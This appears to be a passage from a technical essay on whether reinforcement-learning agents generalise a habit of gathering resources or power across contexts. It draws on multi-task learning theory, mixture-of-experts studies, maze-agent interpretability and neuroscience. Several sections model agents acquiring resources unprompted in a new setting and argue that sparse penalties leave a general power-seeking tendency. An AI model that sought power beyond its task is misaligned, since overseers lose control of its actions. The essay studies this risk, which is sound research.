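A large network can succeed without shared circuits, although the speed argument gives a reason to expect them. Suppose detecting one kind of resource and acting on it takes a circuit of 10,000 weights. A thousand copies, one for each context, would use ten million weights, or 1% of a network with a billion. An agent with a thousand copies can earn the same reward as one with a single shared circuit, so reward alone does not favor the smaller design.

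Copies can accommodate exceptions, such as a task where storage is expensive, and each copy is probably easier to learn than a general detector. A detector for cash only has to read one number off the trading screen, whereas a general detector has to respond to whatever a bank balance and a seam of ore have in common.

### What spare room does to learning

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out how the amount of room affects a network that trains on several tasks at once. Their network has a shared module, which every task uses, and a small output module for each task. In the simplest version everything is linear, and training minimises

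$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert X_i B A_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of tasks, each row of $X_i$ is one example from task $i$, and $y_i$ lists the correct answers. The shared module $B$ turns each example into $r$ features, where $r$ is the module's *capacity*. The output module $A_i$ turns those features into the answer for task $i$.

On its own, each task needs only one feature, the weighted sum of the inputs that best predicts its answers. If $r \geq k$, the shared module can hold all of these features, and each readout can use its own and ignore the rest. Every task then reaches its lowest possible training error, and no task's data affects another task's answers. Wu and colleagues prove that such a solution always exists when $r \geq k$, and they extend the argument to ReLU networks whose shared module is larger than the separate single-task networks combined. In such a solution,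 the shared module consists of separate local circuits, one for each task.

To illustrate what the tasks lose, suppose the input is two numbers, the resources at hand and the time left. In both the trading game and the cloud job, the right score for gathering equals the first number. The trading game supplies thousands of examples, but the cloud job supplies only one, in which both numbers and the right score are 1.

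With a capacity of 1, the trading examples force the single feature to be "resources at hand". The cloud job then has one weight left to learn, and its one example sets that weight to 1, which is correct for every later case. With a capacity of 2, the cloud job can have its own feature, and any two weights that add up to 1 will fit its example. If nothing favours either input, training gives each a weight of 0.5. When the agent later meets a cloud job with resources of 1 and no time left, it computes a score of 0.5 instead of the correct 1. The trading data contain the information needed to correct this error, but training on them never changes the cloud job's feature.

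Suppose the right score in the cloud job is the time left. A single feature can't serve both jobs, and the best compromise has the same total error as learning one job and not the other. (For $k$ unrelated tasks of equal size, Wu and colleagues calculate that the error is the same as leaving $k - r$ tasks unlearned.) With a capacity of 2, the network learns both perfectly. So extra capacity hurts when the contexts have the same rule and little data, and helps when their rules differ.

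Sharing a representation can hurt even when two tasks follow nearly identical rules. In a simulation of two such tasks, Wu and colleagues found that adding the second could worsen performance on the first when the tasks' inputs varied in different directions and the second task had few examples. A shared feature fits best where the data vary most, so it can be accurate for one task and poor for the other.

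They also tested capacity on six real-text tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting questions by type. A network that learned all six did best with 100 units, while the best sizes for six separate networks added up to 1,205. The joint network's average accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 82.6% for the separate ones, although it did worse on two of the six tasks. This fits the theory, but it is a weak test of the claim that large networks keep tasks apart. The joint networks ranged from 5 to 500 units, so none was large enough to contain all six separate networks at their best sizes, and ordinary overfitting could explain why performance fell above 100 units.

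### Whether training uses the room

The theorem proves only that a solution with separate circuits exists. In the example with a capacity of 2, the module could instead hold one feature that both jobs use and leave the second place empty. Both arrangements fit the training data perfectly, so which one the module learns depends on gradient descent, which often favours sharing.

*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* describes a linear network with 1,000 inputs trained on two tasks. The network had enough room to fit any pair of rules independently, so by the capacity result, learning one task did not have to help with the other. But when both tasks depended on the same few inputs, joint training gave better answers on new data than training on one task alone. ReLU networks gave the same result when the two tasks shared six features.

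The explanation is again the preference for small weights, which can arise even without weight decay. According to the same paper, gradient descent with the usual classification loss tends towards solutions with small weights if it runs for long enough, at least in networks built from units like ReLUs. The training algorithm therefore often favours economical solutions even though the reward doesn't, and the capacity result fails to predict what large networks learn when the contexts need exactly the same feature.

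The case for separate circuits is stronger when contexts need similar features rather than identical ones. In the theory for ReLU networks, joint training assigns entirely separate neurons to features that are correlated but not identical. The experiment used features with a cosine similarity of 0.9, or about 26 degrees apart, and joint training beat single-task training only when data were scarce. If the network's earlier layers represent cash and ore in exactly the same direction, one detector will probably serve both, but a difference of 26 degrees may be enough to produce two detectors. An exact match is a demanding condition for contexts that look as different as a trading screen and a strategy map.

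A network with small weights also doesn't necessarily have few neurons. For networks with a single input, *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* found that the solution with the smallest weights is almost always unique and connects the data points with straight lines. This solution generally doesn't have the fewest neurons.

Local circuits have a better chance still if they start ahead. The race in the previous section gave every path the same starting strength, but a cash detector that only has to read a number might be half-built already, while a general resource detector is barely present. Suppose the shared path starts at 0.001 and each local path at 0.1. With three contexts, the same equations now give the local path 0.68 of the final score in each context and the shared path only 0.32. With ten contexts the shared path recovers to 0.80. A head start of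 a hundredfold therefore wins for the copies when contexts are few, and mostly fails when they are many. (In the lazy regime there is hardly a race at all, since each context keeps the features it started with.)

### A maze-solving agent with two habits

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) provide some direct evidence from reinforcement learning in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner proposed and supervised. They examined a network of 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes walked past it towards the top-right corner.

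The agent had evidently learned two heuristics, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right", both of which had led to reward. Blocking could have left it with only one. It probably learned both because heading for the corner brought it close to the cheese but not onto it, so learning to detect the cheese could still increase its reward.

Which heuristic won depended on the maze. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. A simple statistical model using three distances in each maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps to it.

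The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches a map of the maze. They inspected the grids and found 11 channels with high activity at the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affect the agent's choices, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

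When Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value, in channel 55, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there, though not for every location. They scored each target square by the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct route to it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are not entirely comparable, because the edit to the single channel was more than five times as strong as the edit to each of the 11. Real cheese on the square attracted the agent more than either edit did, so the network probably has other circuits that track cheese.

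Mini and colleagues call the agent's representation of its goal "redundant", meaning that several parts of the network carry the same information about where the cheese is. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can leave a network with many copies of one detector, but not that different copies handle different contexts. Redundant copies operate in the same situations, so if one were deleted, the others would compensate and behaviour would change a little everywhere. Deleting a context-specific copy would end the habit only in that copy's context.

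The 11 channels look redundant in this sense, because they respond to cheese in the same mazes. But the test that exchanged their activity replaced all 11 at once, so it can't rule out that some of them matter more in certain mazes. All the mazes also belong to one game with one kind of reward. Redundancy of this kind would weaken Turner's argument about power only slightly. If every context uses all the copies, reward in any context strengthens all of them, and together they behave like one shared feature.

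The stronger evidence for separate circuits in this agent concerns its two heuristics. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was choosing its moves. The agent pursued cheese much less. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it head for the corner more, and doing both at once produced both effects without interference. The two heuristics therefore seem to depend on partly separate activity, although both had led the agent to the same cheese during training. Evidence for the local-circuits view, however, would have to show the same heuristic stored separately for different contexts, whereas these were different heuristics that served one purpose in one context.

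### Contexts that arrive one after another

Agents often encounter contexts one after another, which can produce separate copies even when training on all the contexts together would not. In the earlier example, the agent mastered the trading game before the cloud job, and the shared path took over because the cloud job activated the same feature. If the cloud job activates nothing that the trading game used, no shared path is available to take over, and training can build a separate copy.

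*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) trained a network of two neurons on two tasks, one after the other. In each task, a different "teacher", a fixed network of a single neuron, supplied the correct answers. The trained network forgot the first task most when the two teachers were moderately similar, and relatively little when they were either closely aligned or unrelated.

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) offers an explanation for why forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar. As the new task becomes less similar to the old one, the network relies less on the neuron that has already specialised and more on the idle one. At moderate similarity it uses both, so it alters the old neuron to fit a task that needed a different one. Forgetting was also worst at moderate similarity in a network that learned two tasks of classifying photographs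 of clothing.

For the resource-gathering agent, this suggests that a copy forms when a new context looks unrelated to the old ones and the network has spare neurons. Training on the cloud job then builds a new circuit and leaves the trading game's circuit intact. A large network will usually have spare neurons, but whether the contexts look unrelated depends on the features it has already learned. An agent with a good general concept of resources is therefore much less likely to build copies than one that starts with random weights.

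Training in sequence can also favour reuse. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* found that networks benefited from correlated features when they learned two tasks one after the other, while joint training helped little in the same experiment. A feature from the first task can serve as a starting point and rotate by a few degrees to fit the second. The network then has a single adjusted feature, rather than a shared one or two copies, and that feature may no longer suit the first task.

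### Networks built from separate experts

Some networks have separate circuits by design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, certain layers contain many small sub-networks, called *experts*, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model of this type, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses 8 at a time. Experts that the router passes over contribute nothing to the output, so their weights receive no gradient from that token. If the router sent text about trading to one group of experts and text about mining to another, any habit stored in the experts would have to form separately in each group. (The parts of the model outside the experts would still be common to both.)

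A mixture-of-experts design is worthwhile only if the experts divide the work to some degree. As *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out, experts that all received the same inputs would become duplicates and waste their weights. But the paper gives no reason to expect the division to follow human subjects such as law or biology unless training explicitly aims for that.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a division by subject. The researchers gave three mixture-of-experts models multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects, grouped into nine domains, and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert. For each pair of domains, on average about 87% of the experts most heavily used in at least one domain were among the most heavily used in both. In the layers they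 describe in detail, a group of two to five experts, which they call a "standing committee", received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight in every domain. Common words such as "the" and "which" went to these experts whatever the subject, while technical terms were spread over many others.

Load balancing makes this more surprising, because developers often add a penalty to training that encourages the router to use all experts equally. One of the three models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also has two experts that are always active, which should have left the others free to specialise, but it still had a standing committee among those others.

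Part of the overlap may come from the method, though. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in much the same way whether they are about law or chemistry. They also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. The committee clearly matters for producing an answer, but the model did worse than guessing would, which suggests that it had lost the ability to respond properly and not just its common knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with switching off other experts.

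Other studies also find that experts don't divide neatly by subject, but they don't find that experts are interchangeable either. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared two hypotheses, that each expert covers one coherent subject and that each covers a collection of small, unrelated topics. Under the first, most experts should receive almost no text from a given source while a few receive far more than their share. Some experts were skewed strongly toward particular sources, but across whole layers the mix of sources stayed close to the mix in the text overall, as the second hypothesis predicts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) measured the patterns of activity associated with different experts in six models. The patterns varied about as much within one expert as between experts, which is hard to reconcile with a strict partition. Still, when the researchers held the earlier part of a token's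 route fixed, the router's chosen expert suited the token slightly better than a control expert in all 39 comparisons.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more favourable to specialisation. It describes experts that join word endings to stems, keep sentences grammatical or enforce formatting. A few have a recognisable subject, such as one in the model OLMoE for patent and legal citations. Most of these roles are steps in processing language. An expert that completes word endings could be highly specialised and still work in every context, so specialisation alone doesn't imply context-specific copies.

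For experts to be context-specific copies, two of them would have to do the same job in different contexts. Languages are a good test because much of the work of understanding a sentence is the same in each. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how two models route Hebrew and English. In a Nemotron model, 94 of the 128 experts showed no clear preference for either language, 18 leaned towards Hebrew and 16 towards English. In a Qwen model, 56% of the experts had a preference. The two models have the same general design, so the design alone doesn't determine how much the languages share experts. The preferences could be mild, since the study counted a 10% difference in routing weight as a preference. An expert that leans towards Hebrew may also be doing work that only Hebrew needs, rather than duplicating work done for English.

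An expert that several contexts use can also contain local circuits. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified individual neurons that were important for exactly one subject. In every subject and layer examined, some experts contained more than their share of these neurons, although the same experts also served other subjects. Two contexts may therefore use the same expert but rely on different neurons within it, and the overlap that Wang and colleagues measured would not reveal this. Routing patterns also do not show how an agent stores a habit like gathering resources first, which could span many tokens and layers, including layers without experts.

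## The case for a shared concept with context-specific triggers

An agent can use the same resource detector in every context but learn separately in each one whether to act on what it detects. The speed argument would then apply to the concept of "more resources" but not to the habit of gathering them. This middle position is attractive because the same things often count as resources in different contexts, even when collecting more is useful in only some of them.

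### One feature, several readouts

Suppose the designers change the strategy game so that every player starts with full stores of ore, and mining more neither helps nor hurts. The agent's resource feature has an activity of 1 in all three contexts, and training ends with readouts of 0.8 in the trading game, 0.7 in the cloud job and 0 in the strategy game. By the earlier formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-uf})$, the agent gathers first 69% of the time in the trading game and 67% in the cloud job. In the strategy game it gathers first 50% of the time, so it has no preference.

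The research laboratory is again the fourth context. The feature is active there, but the untrained readout is still 0, so the agent gathers 50% of the time.

With a common readout, all three trained contexts share a single weight. If training minimises the squared error between that weight and the three scores above, the weight settles at their average, 0.5. The agent then gathers 62% of the time in every context, including the laboratory. It gathers too rarely for the trading game, so reward still favours any change that lets the agent treat the contexts differently.

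A network could also have a common readout plus a correction for each of the three contexts. If the weights all start at zero and are trained together, each correction moves with the error in its own context, and the common readout moves with the sum of the three errors. The common readout ends at 0.375, and the corrections end at 0.425, 0.325 and −0.375.

| Wiring behind the shared feature | Push to gather in the trading game, cloud job and strategy game | Push in the laboratory | How often the agent gathers first in the laboratory |
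|---|---|---|---|
| Common readout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Separate readouts | 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Common readout with corrections | 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.375 | 59% |

The last two networks behave identically in training, but only the one with corrections has a general tendency to gather. In that network, the agent learned in the strategy game to suppress a habit it had built in the other two contexts, and nothing suppresses that habit in the laboratory. So it matters a lot whether a trigger is on or off by default.

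Real triggers can probably also be partly active. Suppose the laboratory activates the cloud job's trigger at 0.6 of full strength, because both involve reserving equipment, and the trading game's trigger at 0.2. With separate readouts, the push to gather is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.58$, which is more than the common readout supplied. Separate readouts therefore confine a habit to the context where it was learned only if the network distinguishes sharply between contexts.

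### What finding the feature would establish

Suppose a researcher finds a single resource feature in the agent that is active in all four contexts. This would tell us about the agent's concepts, but all three networks in the table would produce the same finding. Deleting the feature wouldn't distinguish the networks either, because every influence toward gathering in the trained contexts passes through it.

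Amplifying the feature in the laboratory would be more informative. If the researcher doubles its activity from 1 to 2, the agent with a common readout goes from gathering 62% of the time to 73%, the agent with corrections goes from 59% to 68%, and the agent with separate readouts stays at 50%. The researcher could also train the agent not to gather in the trading game and then look at the cloud job. The habit would weaken there under a common readout and survive under separate ones.

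For Turner's argument, this means that evidence that an agent has a general concept of power or resources is not by itself evidence that it values them across contexts. Any capable agent would need such a concept to predict what people will do. But the concept also makes new habits easier to learn, so a habit that starts in one context could spread quickly once the agent earns reward in others.

### Networks that learn many small tasks

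The best-studied examples of this arrangement come from neuroscience, where researchers train *recurrent* networks on sets of laboratory tasks. The units in these networks feed their activity back to one another, which lets the network hold information over time. In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle, waits, and then responds in the same direction (a "pro" task) or the opposite one (an "anti" task). A separate *rule input* specifies the task.

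In an early study, one network of 256 units learned 20 related tasks. Its units formed clusters, most of which handled a process that several tasks shared. For instance, when the researchers silenced one cluster, the network got worse mainly at the anti tasks, which require responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus.

The results for two of the 20 tasks come close to the middle position. In both tasks, the network received two streams of evidence, and the rule determined which one to use for its decision. Training produced one group of units for each stream and a third group that both tasks used. Silencing the first stream's group left the network unable to do that stream's task but didn't affect the others. Silencing the common group damaged performance on all the decision tasks. The network therefore had a shared decision circuit, with a separate gate for each context.

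These gates resemble the switch that stays on until a context turns it off, because the rule input for one task inhibited the group that the other task needed. An unfamiliar rule input might inhibit neither group. Both streams would then reach the decision circuit, and nothing in training would have prevented this.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) followed up this work with 15 tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They found that the clusters implement *dynamical motifs*, recurring patterns of activity that each carry out one operation. For example, the network remembers a direction using a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Its activity settles at one point on the ring and stays there through the delay.

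The end of the delay illustrates how a concept differs from its use. During the delay, the ring lies in directions of activity that the output weights don't read out, so the memory is present but doesn't affect the response. When a signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into directions that the weights do read out, and the same memory now affects the response.

To test whether two tasks use the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues gradually blended one task's rule input into the other's and tracked the stable states at each step. For the pro and anti versions of a memory task, the ring moved smoothly from one to the other without breaking up or vanishing. The two tasks first sent the activity to different places and then used a common ring to remember the required response. (This test is better at detecting sharing than at ruling it out. If the states jump along one path of blends, they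 might still move smoothly along another.)

A large network has room for separate copies, as argued in the previous section, and Driscoll and colleagues looked for them. They trained networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise in the inputs or the units, and were surprised to find that these also shared motifs. They suspect that the networks share motifs because the tasks are built from common subtasks, but add that the dynamics of gradient descent could also contribute. However, three of the 15 tasks had phases so unlike the rest that they kept their own motifs, and much the same tasks were distinct from the rest when the researchers varied the networks' design.

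Silencing clusters gave equally specific results. One cluster rotated the ring into the output. Without it, the network failed on tasks with a delayed response but could still do the others. Even in a memory task, it processed the stimulus almost normally and failed only when it had to respond. A network like this can lose the link between a representation and action across a whole family of tasks while keeping the representation itself.

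In the most relevant test of a new context, Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on 14 tasks and held back a fifteenth, an anti task with a memory delay. They then froze all the weights except those from the new task's rule input, and the network learned the task by adjusting only those. It learned about as fast after training on just two earlier tasks, provided that one contained the anti step and the other the memory step. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked the anti step learned slowly and unreliably.

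So the shared parts were already in place before the new task arrived, but the network could not do the task until it had a new trigger for them. However, Driscoll and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks performed a new task without further training when researchers added together the rule inputs of familiar tasks. A new context that looks like a mixture of old ones may therefore activate existing triggers without further training.

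Some tasks hardly need triggers. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. Four kinds, including risky options and bundles of goods, used largely overlapping patterns of activity, and after training the cue identifying which of the four was present was mostly redundant. The fifth kind presented its options one after another, which required memory. It used a nearly separate pattern, and the cue remained essential for it. This fits the arithmetic above, in which training favors separate readouts only if the contexts call for different responses.

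All these networks learned from correct answers rather than reward, and most received an explicit label for each task. An agent in the world has to infer its context, so its triggers are likely to be less distinct.

### How local lessons can build a general concept

The middle position also needs an account of where the shared concept comes from if training in each context teaches only that context's task. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, showed that training on many narrow tasks can produce one. They described each stimulus by five hidden quantities, like the colour and shape of a berry, then scrambled these into a code of about 200 dimensions in which only about 4% of the units responded to any one stimulus. A second network learned multiple yes-or-no tasks from this code, each defined by a random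 straight boundary through the space of the five quantities.

Johnston and Fusi call a representation *abstract* if a distinction learned in one part of the space holds in the rest. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on the network's last hidden layer, using stimuli from one half of the space, and tested it on the other half. In a stricter test, they checked whether a linear formula could predict the actual value of a hidden quantity in the untrained half.

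| Training tasks | Tasks needed for over 90% correct in the untrained half | Tasks needed to predict values in the untrained half ($r^2$ above 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries through the whole space | 8 | 9 |
| Each task covers only part of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example gives the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

The second row matters most here. Each of its tasks trained the network on a limited region, as the trading game and the cloud job do, yet the network combined what it learned into directions that held across the whole space. Forming this general concept from local experience took a fairly modest number of extra tasks.

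The tasks have to depend on the same underlying quantities. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and randomly labeled each cell "yes" or "no", the network didn't need the five quantities to do the tasks and didn't recover them. But when training included 15 regular tasks, the representation remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks added.

They also repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, using one network to choose the actions and others to predict the reward for each task. Abstract representations again appeared with around ten tasks. The network learned its tasks less reliably, and some stayed near chance throughout training. This is probably the most direct evidence that reward can build a shared concept, though the tasks were single yes-or-no decisions, very different from a long trading game.

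An abstract representation also makes it harder to confine a habit to one context. Suppose the last hidden layer has one direction for resources and an independent one for context. A readout that adds the two can make gathering rarer in the strategy game than in the trading game, but a larger stock of resources still raises the score equally in both. To get readouts of 0.8 and 0 in the two games, the context has to multiply the resource signal, which requires a gate. Without one, what the network learns about resources in one context carries over to the other by default.

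Training can apparently produce the gates when the rules differ enough between contexts. Johnston and Fusi's *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* reports that networks form modules when trained on tasks whose rules change with context. The same pressure to earn reward can therefore produce general directions or separate modules, depending on how much the contexts agree.

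### Common and specific values in the brain

People also have to act on very different rewards, and neuroscientists have spent two decades asking whether the brain values them on a single scale. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reasoned that the circuits that value different rewards must converge somewhere if people can choose between them. To find where, they scanned the brains of hungry and thirsty people making risky choices.

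A *common currency* is a hypothetical single scale for valuing every option. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, start from economists' claim that people choose *as if* they had put every option on one scale. Many kinds of brain wiring could produce that behaviour. To investigate the wiring, Levy and Glimcher pooled earlier brain-imaging studies and concluded that a few areas appear to use a common scale. The main one is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead.

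However, finding the same area active for food and for money is weak evidence of a shared representation. Each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, so separate populations for food and money could occupy the same area and look like one. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) makes this objection and adds that the pattern of activity across many points is better evidence.

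In one experiment, researchers scanned the brains of 13 people while they bid up to four euros for snacks, sums of money and small consumer goods. The researchers trained a program to tell high bids from low ones by the pattern of brain activity for one category of item, then tested it on the others. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a program trained on any one category also worked on the other two. Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, activity patterns in one area tracked the value of food only, and patterns in another tracked the value of consumer goods only. The brain seems to have both a general value code and category-specific ones.

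Pattern analysis only partly answers the objection, because two populations of neurons mixed in the same proportions at every point would still produce matching patterns. The researchers claimed a general code only to the precision this type of scan allows.

The shared pattern could also reflect *saliency*, meaning how much something matters, for good or ill, rather than value. The 2017 paper points out that studies limited to rewards cannot separate the two, because more valuable items also attract more attention. Similarly, a feature in the agent could mark things as worth having or only as worth noticing, and only the first would amount to a value.

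In the middle position, an agent starts with a shared concept, and the context determines whether it acts on that concept. If the general code does represent value, the 2013 findings suggest that the brain works in the reverse order, with specific circuits working out what a thing is worth and passing the result to a general stage that guides choice. An agent built like this would assign value locally but have one readout for everything it valued. It would not gather chemicals in the laboratory until something led it to value them, but from then on it would compare them with cash on the same scale.

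A trigger should also change a person's response to the same item when their goal changes, but few studies have tested this. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a castaway choosing between a wooden chair and a metal one. The wooden chair is better for burning, regardless of how good a seat it is. The paper notes that most earlier studies measured only monetary value or pleasantness and did not vary the goal directly. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (2018), patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted how much people valued options in both social and dietary choices. Telling people to choose with a different goal in mind did not measurably change how well those patterns predicted value. This is some evidence for a general value code that does not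 change with goals, but it is a null result, and the scans could have missed small effects.

Neuroscientists have not settled the matter since. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, still says only that the medial orbitofrontal cortex "potentially" converts values into a common currency. Other researchers doubt that the brain needs to compute values at all, because learned tendencies to act could produce the same choices. Policy gradient training doesn't require a representation of value either, so the human evidence is an imperfect guide to what it produces.

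### Why people don't prize moving their arms

Even a fully shared circuit with a common readout might not amount to a value. In speculative notes on how shards could form, one forum writer observed that people use their arms for almost everything, so if wide use created values, they should care about moving their arms more than about nearly anything else. The writer cared more about walks in parks and beautiful sunsets, and thought moving one's arms matters only for what it makes possible.

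This is a good objection because arm movement meets every condition in the speed argument. It is rewarded in many contexts, and the brain surely reuses much of the same machinery across them. The result is a skill that other parts of the mind use when needed. Similarly, an agent rewarded for gathering resources in a thousand tasks might become very good at gathering but have no tendency to do it unprompted.

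The writer's own suggestion was that values are loops of routines, and that each loop tends to lead the agent into situations where it runs again. A routine that every loop uses gets reinforced even if it doesn't bring about its own use. This would explain why using one's arms doesn't become a value, but the writer was unsure whether the same holds for power. Like arms, power is useful to almost every loop, yet a routine for gaining it might easily come to steer the agent towards more occasions for gaining it.

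The policy gradient suggests a simpler explanation. In a toy model, the agent has a "present" feature, active when resources are present, and a "needed" feature, active when the task needs them. Each has its own readout to gathering, which starts at zero. In half of the training cases the resources are needed, and gathering earns 1 while acting at once earns 0. In the other half they are not needed, and the rewards are reversed. The first updates to the "present" readout cancel out on average, while the "needed" readout grows. Soon the agent mostly gathers when resources are needed, so those cases produce only small updates. The larger updates come from cases where it gathers unneeded resources, and these push the "present" readout below zero. The agent ends up gathering only when resources are needed, however many contexts it trained in.

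People get this kind of training with their arms all day. Reaching when there is nothing to reach for takes effort and gains nothing, so people get a lot of practice at keeping their arms still. Using a skill in many contexts builds the skill without teaching the learner to value using it for its own sake, if the training also includes many occasions when the skill is useless.

Now suppose resources are needed in every training case. The two features are always active together, so reward strengthens their readouts equally. When the total score reaches 4, each readout is 2. The agent then enters the second laboratory described earlier, where stockpiling has a downside and no benefit. Resources are present but not needed, and the "present" readout alone makes the agent gather 88% of the time, unless its reasoning overrides the habit.

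Money may be a closer comparison than arms, since people collect it in order to do other things. In the bidding experiment, money was the only category for which the researchers found no specific value code; its value appeared only in the general code. They suggested that money might not need its own code because people can exchange it for so many other things. But they also suggested that the result might simply reflect the display, which showed the sums as numbers and so left the brain little to work out.

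## Whether updates from different contexts agree or conflict

The shared path won the race between pathways because every context pushed its weights in the same direction. If gathering resources earns reward in one context and loses it in another, the updates partly cancel. Researchers can check for this by calculating how training in each context would change the weights and comparing the results.

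### What a step in one context does to another

Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses in contexts A and B, where a lower loss means more reward. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of these losses, training in A changes the weights by $-\alpha g_A$, where $\alpha$ is again the learning rate. For a small step, the effect on B is

$$L_B(\theta - \alpha g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\alpha \, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

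The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training in A also improves B if the dot product is positive and makes B worse if it is negative, a case researchers call *gradient conflict*. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation for language models trained by reinforcement.

A weight that only one context uses adds nothing to the dot product, because the other context's gradient for it is zero. Fully separate circuits therefore give exactly zero, and any other value means that the contexts share weights. (Zero doesn't prove separation, since agreement over some shared weights can cancel disagreement over others.)

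*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two gradients regardless of their size. It is the gradients' dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose the agent has one shared weight, one local weight for the trading game and one for the cloud job. The shared feature is twice as active as the local ones, so the trading game moves the weights in the direction (2, 1, 0) and the cloud job moves them in the direction (2, 0, 1). The dot product is 4 and each direction has length $\sqrt{5}$, so the cosine between them is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update from the trading game lowers the trading loss by about 0.5 and the cloud loss by about 0.4.

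Suppose reserving machines becomes so expensive that gathering loses reward in the cloud job. Training on the cloud job then lowers the shared weight. The job's local weight still grows, because it feeds whichever action earns reward there, which is now acting immediately. The cloud job's update direction becomes (−2, 0, 1), and its cosine with the other job's update becomes −0.8. If the agent trains in both contexts together, the shared parts cancel and the combined update is (0, 1, 1). Each loss falls by 0.1 per step, compared with 0.9 when the contexts agreed. The agent can still learn both jobs, but learning is nine times slower at first and happens entirely in local circuits.

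A model can keep a shared concept despite this kind of conflict if each context has its own readout. Once the cloud job's readout is negative, a stronger resource signal makes gathering less likely there and more likely in the trading game, and both effects earn reward. Both contexts then strengthen the resource detector. The middle position therefore predicts that updates from the two contexts will agree in the weights that build the feature and overlap little in the weights that read it out. A single cosine for the whole network would obscure this pattern.

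### One exception among ten contexts

Suppose gathering earns reward in nine contexts and loses reward in a tenth. The nine contexts each push the shared weight up by 2 and the tenth pushes it down by 2, so the net change is +16. At first the agent gathers more everywhere, including in the tenth context, where this is a mistake. As the agent masters the other nine, their gradients shrink, and the growing error in the tenth changes that context's local weight so that the agent learns an exception.

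The table shows the final weights if the right score for gathering is 1 in ordinary contexts and −1 in exceptional ones, all weights start at zero, and training minimises the squared error.

| Exceptional contexts, out of ten | Shared push to gather | Local push to gather in an ordinary context | Local push to act at once in an exceptional context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | none |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.78 |
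| 3 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shared push is also what carries over to a new context such as the laboratory. A single exception reduces it by only a fifth, while an even split removes it. Turner's argument therefore still holds if some training tasks penalise power-seeking, provided that many more reward it. A developer who added a few such penalties would mostly teach the agent where not to seek power, and the general tendency would remain.

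### Gradient surgery

Conflicting gradients don't always do harm, because adding them is still the right way to lower the total loss, even if some parts cancel. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict causes serious trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. High curvature means the slope changes a lot within a single step. The update then improves performance less than expected in the context with the larger gradient and harms it more than expected in the other.

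Their remedy, *gradient surgery*, changes the gradients before adding them. If two conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

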